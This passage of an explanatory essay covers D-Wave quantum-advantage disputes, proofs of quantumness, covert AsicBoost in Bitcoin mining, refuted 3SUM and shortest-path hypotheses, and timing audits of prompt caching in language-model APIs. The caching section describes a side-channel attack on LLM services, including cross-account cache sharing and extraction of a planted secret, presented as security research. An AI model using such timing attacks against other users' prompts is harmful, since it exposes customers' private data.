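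The D-Wave Two matched neither prediction. Albash and colleagues attributed this to *cross-talk*, unwanted couplings between neighbouring qubits, and added it to both models. They set its strength to fit the data at α = 1 and kept that strength for other values of α. As α fell, the quantum model closely matched the clustered frequencies, but the magnets did not. The two models also differed on arrangements with the second-lowest energy. At low α, the machine more often produced those with every core spin and three outer spins at −1, while the magnets more often produced those with every outer spin and one core spin at −1.

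Fitting the free settings once and then holding them fixed avoids the repeated adjustments that Pylyshyn objected to in models of memory. But the quantum model needed a correction too, and it still underestimated how strongly the machine favoured the isolated arrangement. Albash and colleagues acknowledge that some other classical model might pass the test. Their experiments also used groups of at most 20 qubits, and running the quantum model on 20 was impractical. The machine could behave quantum mechanically in small groups and still solve 108-qubit problems in a way that the magnet model describes well.

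Models are easier to tell apart when they predict opposite trends. *Computational Role of Collective Tunneling in a Quantum Annealer* (2014) describes 16-qubit problems with a good solution behind an energy barrier and a wrong solution that is easier to reach. Warming the chip should help a classical system cross the barrier but make a quantum system less likely to succeed. The machine's success probability fell as the temperature rose, as the quantum model predicted. The experiment required controlling the chip's temperature, which Albash and colleagues could not do.

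### When outputs can certify a quantum machine

An ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computer if it has enough time and memory. The obvious method stores a number for each of the 2ⁿ possible values of n qubits, which is about 10¹⁵ numbers for 50 qubits. So no set of outputs from a single box is impossible for an ordinary computer. (Two boxes that cannot communicate are a different matter, because entanglement between them can produce correlations that no pair of separate classical boxes could.)

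Outputs can still show that a box is quantum if there is a deadline and good reason to think that no classical machine could meet it. That reason is a lower bound, which also lets a Bitcoin network treat a valid block as evidence of work. The tester must also be able to check the answer, which is often the harder part. Starr (2026) explains in *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't* that checking a quantum computer's results can itself take calculations that are prohibitively hard for classical machines.

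Factoring meets both conditions. A large quantum computer could find the prime factors of a huge number quickly, nobody knows a fast classical method, and anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. But factoring such a number would require a far better quantum computer than showing some quantum behaviour does.

In 2018, Zvika Brakerski, Paul Christiano, Urmila Mahadev, Umesh Vazirani and Thomas Vidick devised a test for that smaller goal, now called a *proof of quantumness*. Vazirani had also worked on the magnet model of the D-Wave One. The test uses a function f that gives each output for exactly two inputs. Computing f is easy, but finding both inputs for the same output is very hard without a secret key.

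1. The tester sends f to the device and keeps the key.
2. The device prepares a superposition of all the inputs, computes f and measures the output, y. This leaves a superposition of the two inputs that give y. The device sends y to the tester.
3. The tester tosses a coin. On heads, the tester asks for either of the two inputs, which the device gets by measuring its qubits. On tails, the tester asks for a string of bits, not all zero, that has a 1 in an even number of the places where the two inputs differ. The device gets this from another kind of measurement.
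4. The tester uses the key to find both inputs and check the reply.

For example, if the two inputs are 0110 and 1010, they differ in the first two places. The string 1101 passes because it has a 1 in both, and 1000 fails because it has a 1 in only one.

A quantum device can answer either question but not both, because each measurement destroys the superposition that the other one needs. But someone could pause an ordinary program after it sends y, copy its memory, and ask each copy a different question. An ordinary program that always passed would therefore give both an input and a valid string for the same y. Brakerski and colleagues prove that no efficient classical program can do this reliably if *learning with errors*, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. The problem is to solve a large set of equations that are each slightly wrong.

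A classical program can cheat by picking an input, computing y from it, and guessing when the coin comes up tails. This succeeds three quarters of the time, and the proof shows that no efficient classical strategy does noticeably better. At that rate, the chance of passing 100 rounds in a row is about 3 in 10 trillion.

Passing shows that the box contains a device capable of this quantum task, but not that its answer to some other calculation is right. Mahadev's *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018) showed how to check such an answer. Earlier work had shown how to turn a quantum calculation into a state that has low energy only if the claimed answer is correct. A tester who could measure each qubit in either of two ways could estimate the state's energy. Mahadev's tester has no quantum equipment, so the device has to make the measurements, and the protocol prevents it from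 reporting made-up results.

For each qubit, the tester sends a function that is either two-to-one, like f, or one-to-one, and the device cannot determine which. The device links the qubit to the function and sends back an output, which commits it to a particular state. The tester then either checks this commitment or asks for a measurement. The device measures the same way for both kinds of function, but the tester uses a key to decode the result as one kind of measurement if the function was two-to-one and the other kind if it was one-to-one. A dishonest device therefore cannot determine which measurement it is faking. This protocol requires learning with errors to be hard even for quantum computers, because a dishonest device may have a quantum computer.

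Users could not run either test on the D-Wave One because they could enter only couplings and fields. Companies that build more flexible quantum computers have tried other checks. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* (2026) announced three papers with built-in validation, including one in which the company Algorithmiq validates the computation process instead of comparing the result with a classical answer.

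### The claim to be beyond classical reach

By 2025 D-Wave was claiming that its machines could do something classical computers cannot. King, Nocera and colleagues (2024), in *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, which *Science* published in March 2025 under another title, used D-Wave's annealers to simulate magnetic materials. The simulation starts with a strong transverse field and removes it within nanoseconds. The aim is to reproduce the resulting distribution of spins. The main comparisons with classical methods used runs of 7 and 20 nanoseconds, at least 250 times shorter than those on the D-Wave One. Daniel Lidar, who worked on both Boixo's and Albash's studies, called this speed "really a game changer" in Physics World's *D-Wave Systems claims quantum advantage but some physicists are not convinced*, because a run can now finish before the qubits lose their quantum state.

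King and colleagues first checked small cases, including square grids of up to 8 × 8 spins, against near-exact calculations on supercomputers. Comparing full distributions would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so they mainly compared correlations between pairs of spins. If cᵢⱼ is the average of sᵢsⱼ in the annealer's samples and c̃ᵢⱼ is the correct value, the error is

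ε = √( Σ(cᵢⱼ − c̃ᵢⱼ)² / Σc̃ᵢⱼ² )

The best classical method tested, *matrix product states*, compresses the quantum state into a chain of tables. Doubling the width of the tables multiplies the running time by eight. On the square grids, the annealer's error stayed about the same as the grids grew, but the table width needed to match it grew exponentially. According to D-Wave (2026), the estimated running time for the largest problems was nearly a million years on the Frontier supercomputer.

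That figure is for one method, so it puts only an upper limit on the time a classical computer needs. Showing that the problem is beyond classical reach requires a lower limit. King and colleagues tried other methods and found them worse, which is evidence that the problem is hard, but a method they didn't try might be faster.

Two replies appeared the same month. In *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, Mauron and Carleo (2025) simulated up to 128 spins on a diamond lattice with errors below 7%. In *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025) arranged the tables in the same pattern as the material, whereas King and colleagues had used a chain. They combined the tables using *belief propagation*, a technique from the 1980s in which each table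 receives only a short summary of the rest of the network. Tindall did many of the first calculations on a laptop.

*Science* published the second reply in May 2026. According to Physics World's *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks*, the reply's method had lower errors than the annealer on the cylindrical and diamond lattices and about the same on the cubic one. The institute behind the work announced it in the Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions* (2026).

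D-Wave rejected the word "overturns". Its researchers had already argued in *Comment on* (2025), a reply to the tensor-network preprint, that the new methods narrow the range of problems classical computers can't handle but don't eliminate it. In May 2026 D-Wave listed what the classical work still hadn't covered: the largest three-dimensional lattices, the highly connected *biclique* lattice, some of the hardest sets of couplings, and measurements of four spins at a time or of the whole state.

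Asking for four-spin measurements is reasonable because pair correlations can miss a large difference between two distributions. Suppose four spins are random except that their product is always +1. Every pair is uncorrelated, as with four independent coin tosses, but half of the 16 arrangements never appear.

*Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* (Sels, 2026) applied an approximate classical method that needs little computation to the biclique lattice, which had previously been out of reach. *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026) reports that this method reproduced how the overall order of the spins varies from one problem to another and how it changes with size. This weakens part of the original evidence. King and colleagues could not calculate the right answers for their largest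 problems, so they checked that the annealer's results changed with size as theory predicts. A classical program that needs little computation can apparently pass a similar check on the biclique lattice.

Wiersema co-wrote D-Wave's *Science* paper and now works at the Flatiron Institute, where Tindall's team is based. Wiersema simulated all four lattices with a different method, which came close to the annealer's accuracy on the cases with reliable reference answers but did less well on the larger cubic ones. On a 72-spin biclique problem, too large for a reference answer, the simulation and the annealer differed by about 7.6%. Their agreement is encouraging evidence for both results, but either can serve as an independent check on the other only if we already trust it.

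As of September 2026, classical methods have matched many of the results that D-Wave called out of reach, but nobody has reproduced the full set, so neither "overturned" nor "a million years" describes the dispute well. The annealer is also still much faster on some problems, taking seconds where Wiersema's simulations took hundreds of hours on graphics chips. The main step in the simulation takes time proportional to the sixth power of the number of spins, so doubling the spins multiplies the time by 64, and the largest cases still require too much computation. Wiersema stresses that this scaling applies to the present method and is not a lower bound.

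## Bitcoin miners who do less work per hash

If no ordinary computer could produce an answer in time, the answer is evidence of a quantum machine. Similarly, in Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central bank, an answer serves as evidence of effort. Bitcoin's users keep a shared record of payments in batches called blocks, and computers called miners compete to add the next block and collect a reward. To add one, a miner has to solve a puzzle that takes a huge number of attempts. The solution is called a *proof of work*. Other users see only the finished block, and they take it as evidence that somebody used a lot of computing power to produce it.

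In 2017 Bitcoin developers accused an unnamed miner of secretly doing less computation per hash than its competitors. The dispute was hard to settle because a miner can produce the same block with or without the reduced computation.

### What a valid block shows

Each block has an 80-byte header that summarises its contents. The miner puts the header through SHA-256, a *hash function* that turns any data into a random-looking 256-bit number, then hashes the result the same way. If the final number is below a target, the block is valid. If not, the miner changes the *nonce*, a 4-byte number at the end of the header, and tries again. Nobody knows how to avoid this trial and error, but anyone can check a finished header with a single attempt.

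Suppose the target is 2²³⁶, so a valid hash must begin with at least 20 zero bits. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 2²⁰, so a miner needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. For a single block, one miner in ten will succeed within about 110,000 attempts, and one in ten will need more than 2.4 million. Over 100 blocks the variation mostly averages out, and the total will be within 20% of 105 million attempts about 95% of the time.

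A series of blocks is therefore good evidence of how many attempts miners made, if SHA-256 has no undiscovered shortcut. But it doesn't show how much energy each attempt took.

### How AsicBoost works

SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte chunks. A straightforward attempt takes three chunks, two for the padded header and one for the second round of hashing. Miners soon found ways to reduce this work. For example, the nonce is in the header's second chunk, so a miner can process the first chunk once and reuse the result for every nonce. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) combines several such shortcuts and reduces the work per attempt from 3 chunks' worth to about 1.89. It leaves open whether machines already on sale used the same shortcuts, though one manufacturer had mentioned on internet forums that its own saved about 30%.

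Timo Hanke and Sergio Demian Lerner invented AsicBoost, which saves further work. It depends on how the header divides into chunks, which *AsicBoost* (Hanke, 2016) describes as follows:

| Field | Bytes | Chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | 4 | 1 |
| Hash of the previous block | 32 | 1 |
| Merkle root, first part | 28 | 1 |
| Merkle root, last part | 4 | 2 |
| Time | 4 | 2 |
| Difficulty | 4 | 2 |
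| Nonce | 4 | 2 |
| Padding | 48 | 2 |

The *Merkle root* is a single hash that depends on every transaction in the block and on their order.

SHA-256 handles each chunk in two stages. It first *expands* the chunk into a schedule of 64 four-byte words, and then *compresses* the schedule by mixing its words, one at a time, into a running state. The state carries over from one chunk to the next, but the expansion depends only on the chunk itself. Once an ordinary miner has processed chunk 1, each new nonce takes four jobs: expanding chunk 2, compressing it, and then expanding and compressing once more for the second round of hashing. AsicBoost saves most of the work of expanding chunk 2:

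1. The miner prepares several headers that differ in chunk 1 but have the same chunk 2.
2. The miner processes chunk 1 of each header and stores the resulting states.
3. The miner picks a nonce and expands chunk 2 once.
4. The miner combines that expansion with each stored state in turn, and finishes each attempt in the usual way.
5. The miner moves on to the next nonce and repeats steps 3 and 4.

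With four headers, four attempts take 13 jobs instead of 16. If each job takes the same amount of work, as Hanke assumes for simplicity, this saves 18.75%. With n headers the saving is (n − 1)/(4n), which is 12.5% for two headers and 23.4% for sixteen, and it never reaches 25%. Hanke puts the practical gain at about 20%, in both electricity and the cost of chips.

Each attempt still gives the hash that an ordinary miner would get from the same header. A valid block represents as many attempts as before, but each attempt takes less work.

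### A visible method and a hidden one

A miner can make headers with the same chunk 2 in two ways. In the *overt* form of AsicBoost, the miner changes the version number, which is in chunk 1. This takes almost no effort, but the winning block has an unusual version number that anyone can see.

In the *covert* form, the miner leaves the version number alone and looks for different Merkle roots that end in the same 4 bytes. Finding two takes about 2¹⁶ random roots, and finding four takes about 2²⁴. To get a root, a miner hashes the transactions in pairs, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. Changing a transaction means recalculating one hash at every level of this tree, about 13 for each new root.

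*BIP proposal* (Maxwell, 2017), a message to a mailing list for Bitcoin developers, describes a method that takes much less computation. The miner can prepare 4,096 versions of the left half of the tree by changing the *coinbase* (the transaction that pays the miner's reward), and 4,096 versions of the right half by rearranging its transactions. Joining every left half to every right half gives 2²⁴ roots, each of which takes one extra hash. The miner can try each header with all 2³² nonces, so four headers with matching endings allow 17 billion attempts, or about 1,000 for every hash used in preparation.

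The miner publishes only the winning header. It contains one Merkle root, and nobody else sees the roots that shared its ending.

### The accusation and the reply

Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, sent the message on 5 April 2017. It reported that reverse engineering of a major manufacturer's mining chip had revealed an undocumented ability to use AsicBoost. Maxwell estimated that the method could save up to 30% of a miner's energy costs, though 20% was more likely. (The higher figure is above the 25% limit in Hanke's simplified count.)

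Maxwell also estimated that the method could be worth as much as $100 million a year. This assumes a miner with half of the network's computing power and a 30% power advantage, in a market where mining otherwise only breaks even. The estimate works if all miners together spent about $670 million a year, nearly all of it on electricity. A miner with half of the computing power would then spend $335 million, and a 30% saving would be worth about $100 million. The more likely saving of 20% would be worth about $67 million.

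The covert form could also give miners a reason to oppose improvements to Bitcoin. Segregated Witness, or SegWit, was a proposed upgrade in which miners would put an extra hash in the coinbase transaction. This hash would depend on the block's other transactions and their order, so rearranging the right half of the tree would also change the left half. Miners could no longer prepare the halves separately and combine them. Maxwell thought this incompatibility would explain much of some miners' behaviour. The proposed fix would have required every block to contain such a hash for a limited period, even if its miner did not use SegWit. It would have left the overt form alone because that form was easy to detect and did little harm.

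Maxwell had not named the manufacturer, but Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, replied within two days. In *Regarding Recent Allegations and Smear Campaigns*, Bitmain acknowledged that its chips, like those of some other manufacturers, had a circuit that supports AsicBoost. It said it had tried the method on Bitcoin's test network but had never used it on the real one. It also said that Maxwell's mathematics was wrong, that the method was impractical in production, and that AsicBoost was an engineering optimisation, not an attack.

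Lerner, the co-inventor, also objected to the word "attack". Lerner (2017), in *BIP Proposal*, reissued Maxwell's text with "attack" changed to "optimization". Lerner left out the $100 million and wrote that the payoff would depend on how much effort went into designing the chips.

Bitmain's reply established what its chips could do, but not how Bitmain or its customers had used them. In *BIP proposal*, mailing-list member praxeology_guy (2017) passed on Maxwell's account that the chips let a user set SHA-256's starting state. AsicBoost needs this feature, and its overt and covert forms use it in much the same way, so finding it doesn't show that anyone had used the covert form, or AsicBoost at all.

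### Looking for signs in the blocks

Some people looked for signs of covert AsicBoost in the public record of blocks. A block with few or no transactions has a small Merkle tree, so its miner can generate new Merkle roots with little computation. A miner who used covert AsicBoost might therefore produce many small or empty blocks. BitMEX's *An Overview of the Covert ASICBOOST Allegation* lists such blocks among the alleged evidence, along with the chips, the patents and the opposition to SegWit. It concludes that the allegations might be true but the evidence is not conclusive.

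According to BitMEX's *Empty Block Data by Mining Pool*, 1.8% of blocks from AntPool, a group of miners run by Bitmain, were empty in 2017, compared with 0.0% for its competitor Bitfury. But AntPool also reportedly started work on each new block before fully checking the previous one. A miner who does this can't yet tell which transactions are still waiting, so it is safest to leave them all out. BitMEX considered this the more likely explanation. In *Non Empty Smaller Block Data By Mining Pool*, BitMEX looked at small blocks that were not empty and did not find strong evidence there either.

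Mizrahi (2017), in *BIP proposal*, argued that analysing blocks was pointless, because a miner could use the covert form without reordering any transactions. Bitmain's denial was therefore impossible to verify. Maxwell's message supports part of this argument, since it mentions swapping a few transactions for others as an alternative to rearranging them. A test that looks for empty blocks or strange ordering is unlikely to catch a miner who avoids both. It can also raise false alarms, because miners have other reasons to publish empty blocks.

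An electricity meter would have been more useful. Someone inside a mine could have divided the energy used by the number of attempts and compared the result with the same chips running normally. Outsiders couldn't take that measurement, and the evidence about the chips came from taking a chip apart.

SegWit took effect in August 2017. The overt form became common after a 2018 proposal set aside 16 bits of the version field for miners to vary freely. That October, Bitmain released software that turned on overt AsicBoost in its machines.

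### The cheapest way to an answer

If two miners publish the same valid block and one used 20% less energy, the block can't show that either miner used more energy than the more efficient method needs. In general, an output can prove at most that its producer used at least the minimum resources needed to obtain it. Showing that someone used a less efficient method takes other evidence, such as a meter reading or a cryptographic proof of a program's execution.

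This limits what Bitcoin gains from cheaper attempts. Bitmain argued that if every miner could use AsicBoost, the total number of attempts would rise and the network would be stronger. If an attempt takes 20% less energy, miners can make 25% more attempts for the same electricity bill. But the extra attempts protect Bitcoin only against attackers who don't have AsicBoost. Attackers who have it get the same savings, so attacking the network costs them about as much as before.

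Someone who knows the puzzle in advance can solve it early and then reply immediately, with almost no further work. Bitcoin prevents most of this precomputation by including the previous block's hash in each header, so miners cannot begin useful work on a block until they know the one before it.

People can also use results that others computed. Members of a mining pool, a group that shares its rewards, make the attempts, and the pool's operator may publish a block without doing any hashing. The block shows that somebody did the work but not who. Thieves can't claim a finished block as their own, though, because changing who gets the reward changes the Merkle root and therefore the hash, which will then almost certainly miss the target.

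Solving many puzzles together may take less work than solving them one at a time. Formal definitions of proof of work rule out large savings of this kind, but they usually ignore constant factors. Under such definitions, a 20% saving doesn't count as a weakness, even though it matters to a miner who pays for electricity.

### Functions with no best program

The best possible certificate would be a lower bound equal to the resources the best program uses. But some functions have no best program, as the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in his *speed-up theorem*, published in 1967. For any computable amount of speed-up, there is a function f such that, for every program that computes f, another computes it faster by at least that amount on all sufficiently large inputs. For example, if the speed-up is exponential and one program takes 2ᵗ steps on a large input, another takes at most t steps.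 That program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end.

The proof constructs f one input at a time:

1. List all possible programs as P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. For each input n, give each of the programs from P₀ to Pₙ a limit on its number of steps. The limits fall very steeply along the list, so P₀ has the highest.
2. Find the first program, among those not already crossed off, that finishes on input n within its limit. Choose f(n) to be different from its output, and cross it off. If there is no such program, let f(n) be 0.
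3. A program that kept finishing within its limit would eventually be crossed off, and a crossed-off program gives at least one wrong answer. Every program that does compute f must therefore exceed its limit on all large inputs.
4. The obvious way to compute f is to run the listed programs up to their limits, and the early ones take the longest. But only finitely many of the first k programs are ever crossed off. A program for f can store that information and, on large inputs, skip the first k programs.

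A larger k gives a faster program, and k can be as large as we like. However, no general procedure can work out which of the first k programs will be crossed off, so a faster program can exist without anyone knowing how to write it.

Blum's theorem allows lower bounds for such a function, but no program comes close to meeting them on all large inputs. The theorem applies to memory as well as time. The functions in the proof are artificial, though, and nobody would choose one for a proof of work. For more useful problems, usually nobody can prove a strong enough lower bound, so people assume one.

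### Two assumptions that failed

One famous assumption concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −7, 1, 2, 5 does, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The textbook method takes time proportional to n², and decades of research had improved it only slightly, so computer scientists assumed that no algorithm could reduce the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption about *all-pairs shortest paths*, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The standard methods take time proportional to n³ for n points.

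Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 for whole numbers of reasonable size. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that depended on the difficulty of a related problem, and it found a faster method instead, without further human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and Claude checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean.

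Earlier work had shown how to convert both problems into multiplying an N×D matrix by a D×N matrix, where D is much smaller than N. The product has N² entries, but the conversion needs at most N²/√D of them. Calculating those entries separately takes about N²√D operations, and calculating the whole product takes at least N². The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 when D is at most N^(1/18).

It starts from a known method that splits a multiplication into many smaller ones, and skips the smaller ones that no wanted entry depends on. This saves time because many wanted entries depend on the same small multiplications. AsicBoost similarly does part of a calculation once and uses it for several results.

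Earlier proofs gave lower bounds for these problems, but only for restricted kinds of algorithm. For example, any shortest-path algorithm that works only by comparing path lengths takes time at least proportional to n³. The new algorithm avoids this limit by converting the problem into one about counting triangles in a network without lengths.

Simpler versions followed within weeks. Karingula and Lovett (2026) give a shorter argument with weaker exponents in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) solve 3SUM without matrix multiplication in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. They also refute the corresponding hypothesis for sums of five or any larger odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open.

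The practical effect is tiny so far. For a million numbers, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 divides the running time by only about 1.011, and the new algorithm's enormous constant factors outweigh that gain. But even a small exception makes the hypothesis false, which undermines any certificate that depends on it.

In *Proofs of Useful Work*, Ball, Rosen and colleagues (2017) designed proofs of work around 3SUM, all-pairs shortest paths and Orthogonal Vectors, the problem of deciding whether a list of vectors of zeros and ones contains two that never have a 1 in the same place. The 3SUM puzzle is guaranteed to take nearly n² time if 3SUM does. Since 3SUM takes less, that guarantee no longer applies, and neither does the one for the shortest-paths puzzle.

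This doesn't mean that anyone can now solve those puzzles faster. The guarantee relies on the fact that a fast way to solve the puzzle would give a fast algorithm for 3SUM, but the converse need not hold. A designer could also keep a weaker guarantee by assuming only that 3SUM takes at least n^1.9 time, but there is little reason to trust that number now that the exponent has started to fall.

The version based on Orthogonal Vectors keeps its guarantee. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not speed up that problem, and they explain why their technique doesn't seem to work on it. Ball, Garay and colleagues use the same assumption in *Towards Permissionless Consensus in the Standard Model via Fine-Grained Complexity*, which presents a protocol that lets strangers agree on a shared record, as Bitcoin's users do.

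Bitcoin's own puzzle doesn't depend on any of these problems. Its users assume that SHA-256 has no exploitable pattern, and nobody has shown that finding one would require solving a well-studied hard problem. If someone found one, a valid block would no longer be good evidence even of how many attempts the miner made.

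## Prompt caching in language model services

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, save work much as Bitcoin miners do with AsicBoost. The companies store intermediate results from one request and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. Reuse should not change the reply, but it makes the reply start sooner. In 2024, researchers at Stanford used this difference in timing to find companies that were reusing one customer's results for another.

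### How a service produces a reply

A language model works with *tokens*, units of text that are often parts of words. A service answers a request as follows:

1. It splits the prompt into tokens.
2. It runs the model on all of the prompt's tokens. For each one, the model calculates sets of numbers called keys and values, which let later tokens refer back to it.
3. The model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the service picks one at random according to these probabilities.
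4. The service runs the model on the new token and repeats step 3 until the reply is complete.

The service stores the keys and values in a *key-value cache* so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. *Prompt caching* keeps them after the reply is finished. In most chat models, each token can refer only to earlier tokens, so the keys and values for a prompt's opening don't depend on what follows. If a thousand customers' questions follow the same long instructions, the service can process those instructions once. The opening must match exactly, so a prompt with a different first word can't use anything stored after that word.

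According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can cut the time to the first token by up to 80%. It also lowers the bill when requests share an opening. According to OpenAI's current guide, storing an opening on its recent models costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it usually costs 0.1 times. Over ten requests, the shared opening then costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, instead of 10 times.

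Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that customers get the same response they would get without caching. OpenAI says that caching doesn't change how the model generates tokens, though two identical requests can still get different replies because tokens are picked at random. Someone who sees only the outputs therefore shouldn't learn anything about the cache, but a customer who also times the responses might learn something.

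### Timing 17 companies

Suppose a company shares its cache among all its customers. If a prompt that you have never sent gets an unusually fast reply, somebody else has probably just sent one with the same opening. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for this at 17 companies in September and October 2024. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a service.) The researchers played both the "victim" and the "attacker":

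- To attempt a cache hit, the victim sent a random prompt 1, 5 or 25 times. The attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and timed the response.
- To produce a miss, the attacker sent a new random prompt and timed the response.

Each prompt was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. Two such prompts have less than 1 chance in 10²⁵ of sharing their first 15 tokens, so a prompt meant to miss the cache would almost certainly not match an earlier one by accident. The researchers limited replies to one token, which made the response time equal to the time to the first token. They collected 250 response times for cache hits and 250 for misses, in random order.

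If a company caches nothing, attempted cache hits and misses have the same distribution of times. Gu and colleagues used a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether attempted hits tended to be faster. For every duration, the test subtracts the share of misses that had finished by then from the share of attempted hits that had, and it takes the largest difference. If 60% of attempted hits but only 20% of misses had finished within 0.3 seconds, the difference at that point would be 40 percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a largest difference at least as big as the one observed if the two distributions are the same.

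The researchers required a p-value below 10⁻⁸. When they ran several tests to answer one question, they divided this threshold by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction), which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 10⁻⁸. With 250 measured times of each kind, a lead of about 28 percentage points is enough to meet even their strictest threshold.

The researchers started with the easiest case, one user repeating an identical prompt, and continued only where they detected caching. They then changed the prompt's ending and tested one user, two users in the same organisation, and two users in different organisations. They detected caching at eight companies, seven of which shared the cache among all customers.

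| Company | Model | Widest sharing detected | Victim requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 |
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1 |
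| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation | 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | One organisation | 1 |

On Replicate, the p-value was 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰, the smallest possible with 500 timings, so every attempted hit was faster than every miss. The last two rows match what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about their caches, a useful check on the method.

A negative result from a timing test is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Timing tests detected no caching at nine companies, including DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's responses included a count of cached tokens, which confirmed that the researchers had produced cache hits.

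Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct another user's prompt token by token. An attacker would have to guess each token and look for a slightly faster response, and one mistake would spoil every later guess. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own guess may now be in the cache.

### What the times showed about a hidden design

The audit included OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OpenAI had not published the model's design, but Gu and colleagues concluded that it is a decoder because they found cache hits between prompts with the same beginning and different endings. In a decoder, the intermediate results for each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the service can reuse the results for a shared beginning. In an encoder, the other main kind of embedding model, each token's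 results depend on the whole text, so a new ending changes them all and the service can't reuse them.

Timing alone could not have shown this. The inference also assumes that the model is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. The researchers had to rule out that OpenAI was returning a stored result for a similar prompt, so they checked that the numbers it returned changed when the prompt's ending did.

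The numbers in the responses also showed whether the cache had been used. In one series of 25 identical requests, most responses took around 0.09 seconds and began with 0.00534875. The six that took less than 0.04 seconds began with 0.00535751. Gu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI stored the keys and values with fewer digits than the model normally uses. The cached and uncached computations were therefore not quite input-output equivalent, and an observer who knew the pattern could have recognised a cache hit without timing the response.

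### Newer audits

Gu and colleagues told the companies about their results in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model. OpenAI now says that organisations never share caches. On its own platform, Anthropic also separates the caches of workspaces within an organisation.

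In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that used them directly. All three did share caches between customers whose requests went through OpenRouter, a relay that gives customers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter forwards requests under its own credentials, so its customers all look like one organisation to the company running the model. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own credentials.

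Fahey measured response times and checked the companies' counts of cached tokens, and the two often disagreed. Groq's counts showed a 100% hit rate between OpenRouter accounts, but the timing difference was far from significant. In a direct test with one account, Groq's hits were slower on average than its misses, at 0.77 seconds against 0.46. At Fireworks, only the response times revealed the sharing. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared opening, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware.

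In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) mainly used cached-token counts to test whether accounts share a cache. Alice sends a new prompt, Bob sends the same prompt from another account, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated one. If only the second and third requests show cached tokens, Bob has read from Alice's cache. If only the third does, the cache works but isn't shared with Bob. They found sharing between accounts for 12 of 28 models on OpenRouter, which carried about a third of the traffic they considered. On one route, they also recovered eight consecutive positions of a secret they had planted, so token-by-token extraction is possible under some conditions.

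A relay can't always fix this by giving each customer a separate workspace, because Anthropic limits an organisation to 100 workspaces. Sun and colleagues suggest adding a customer's identity to the prompt after any public opening, such as the standard instructions of a coding tool. Customers could then share the public part but nothing after it, and the estimated cost would rise by 1.7–2.5%.

### Drafting with a smaller model

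Prompt caching shortens the wait before a reply starts. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced *speculative decoding*, which speeds up generation of the reply itself. A large model often spends more time fetching its parameters from memory than doing arithmetic with them, so it can check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one. A small model therefore drafts a few tokens, and the large model calculates its own probabilities for all those positions in one run. The service accepts drafted tokens in order until it rejects one, then replaces that token and discards the ones after it.

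The service accepts a token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is its probability under the large model and q its probability under the small one. After a rejection, it picks a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q).

Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The large model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the small model gives 0.8 and 0.2.

- The small model drafts "no" with probability 0.2. The large model rates "no" more highly than that, so the service always accepts it.
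- The small model drafts "yes" with probability 0.8, and the service accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This produces "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.
- The service rejects "yes" with the remaining probability of 0.2. Only "no" is more likely under the large model than under the small one, so the replacement is always "no".

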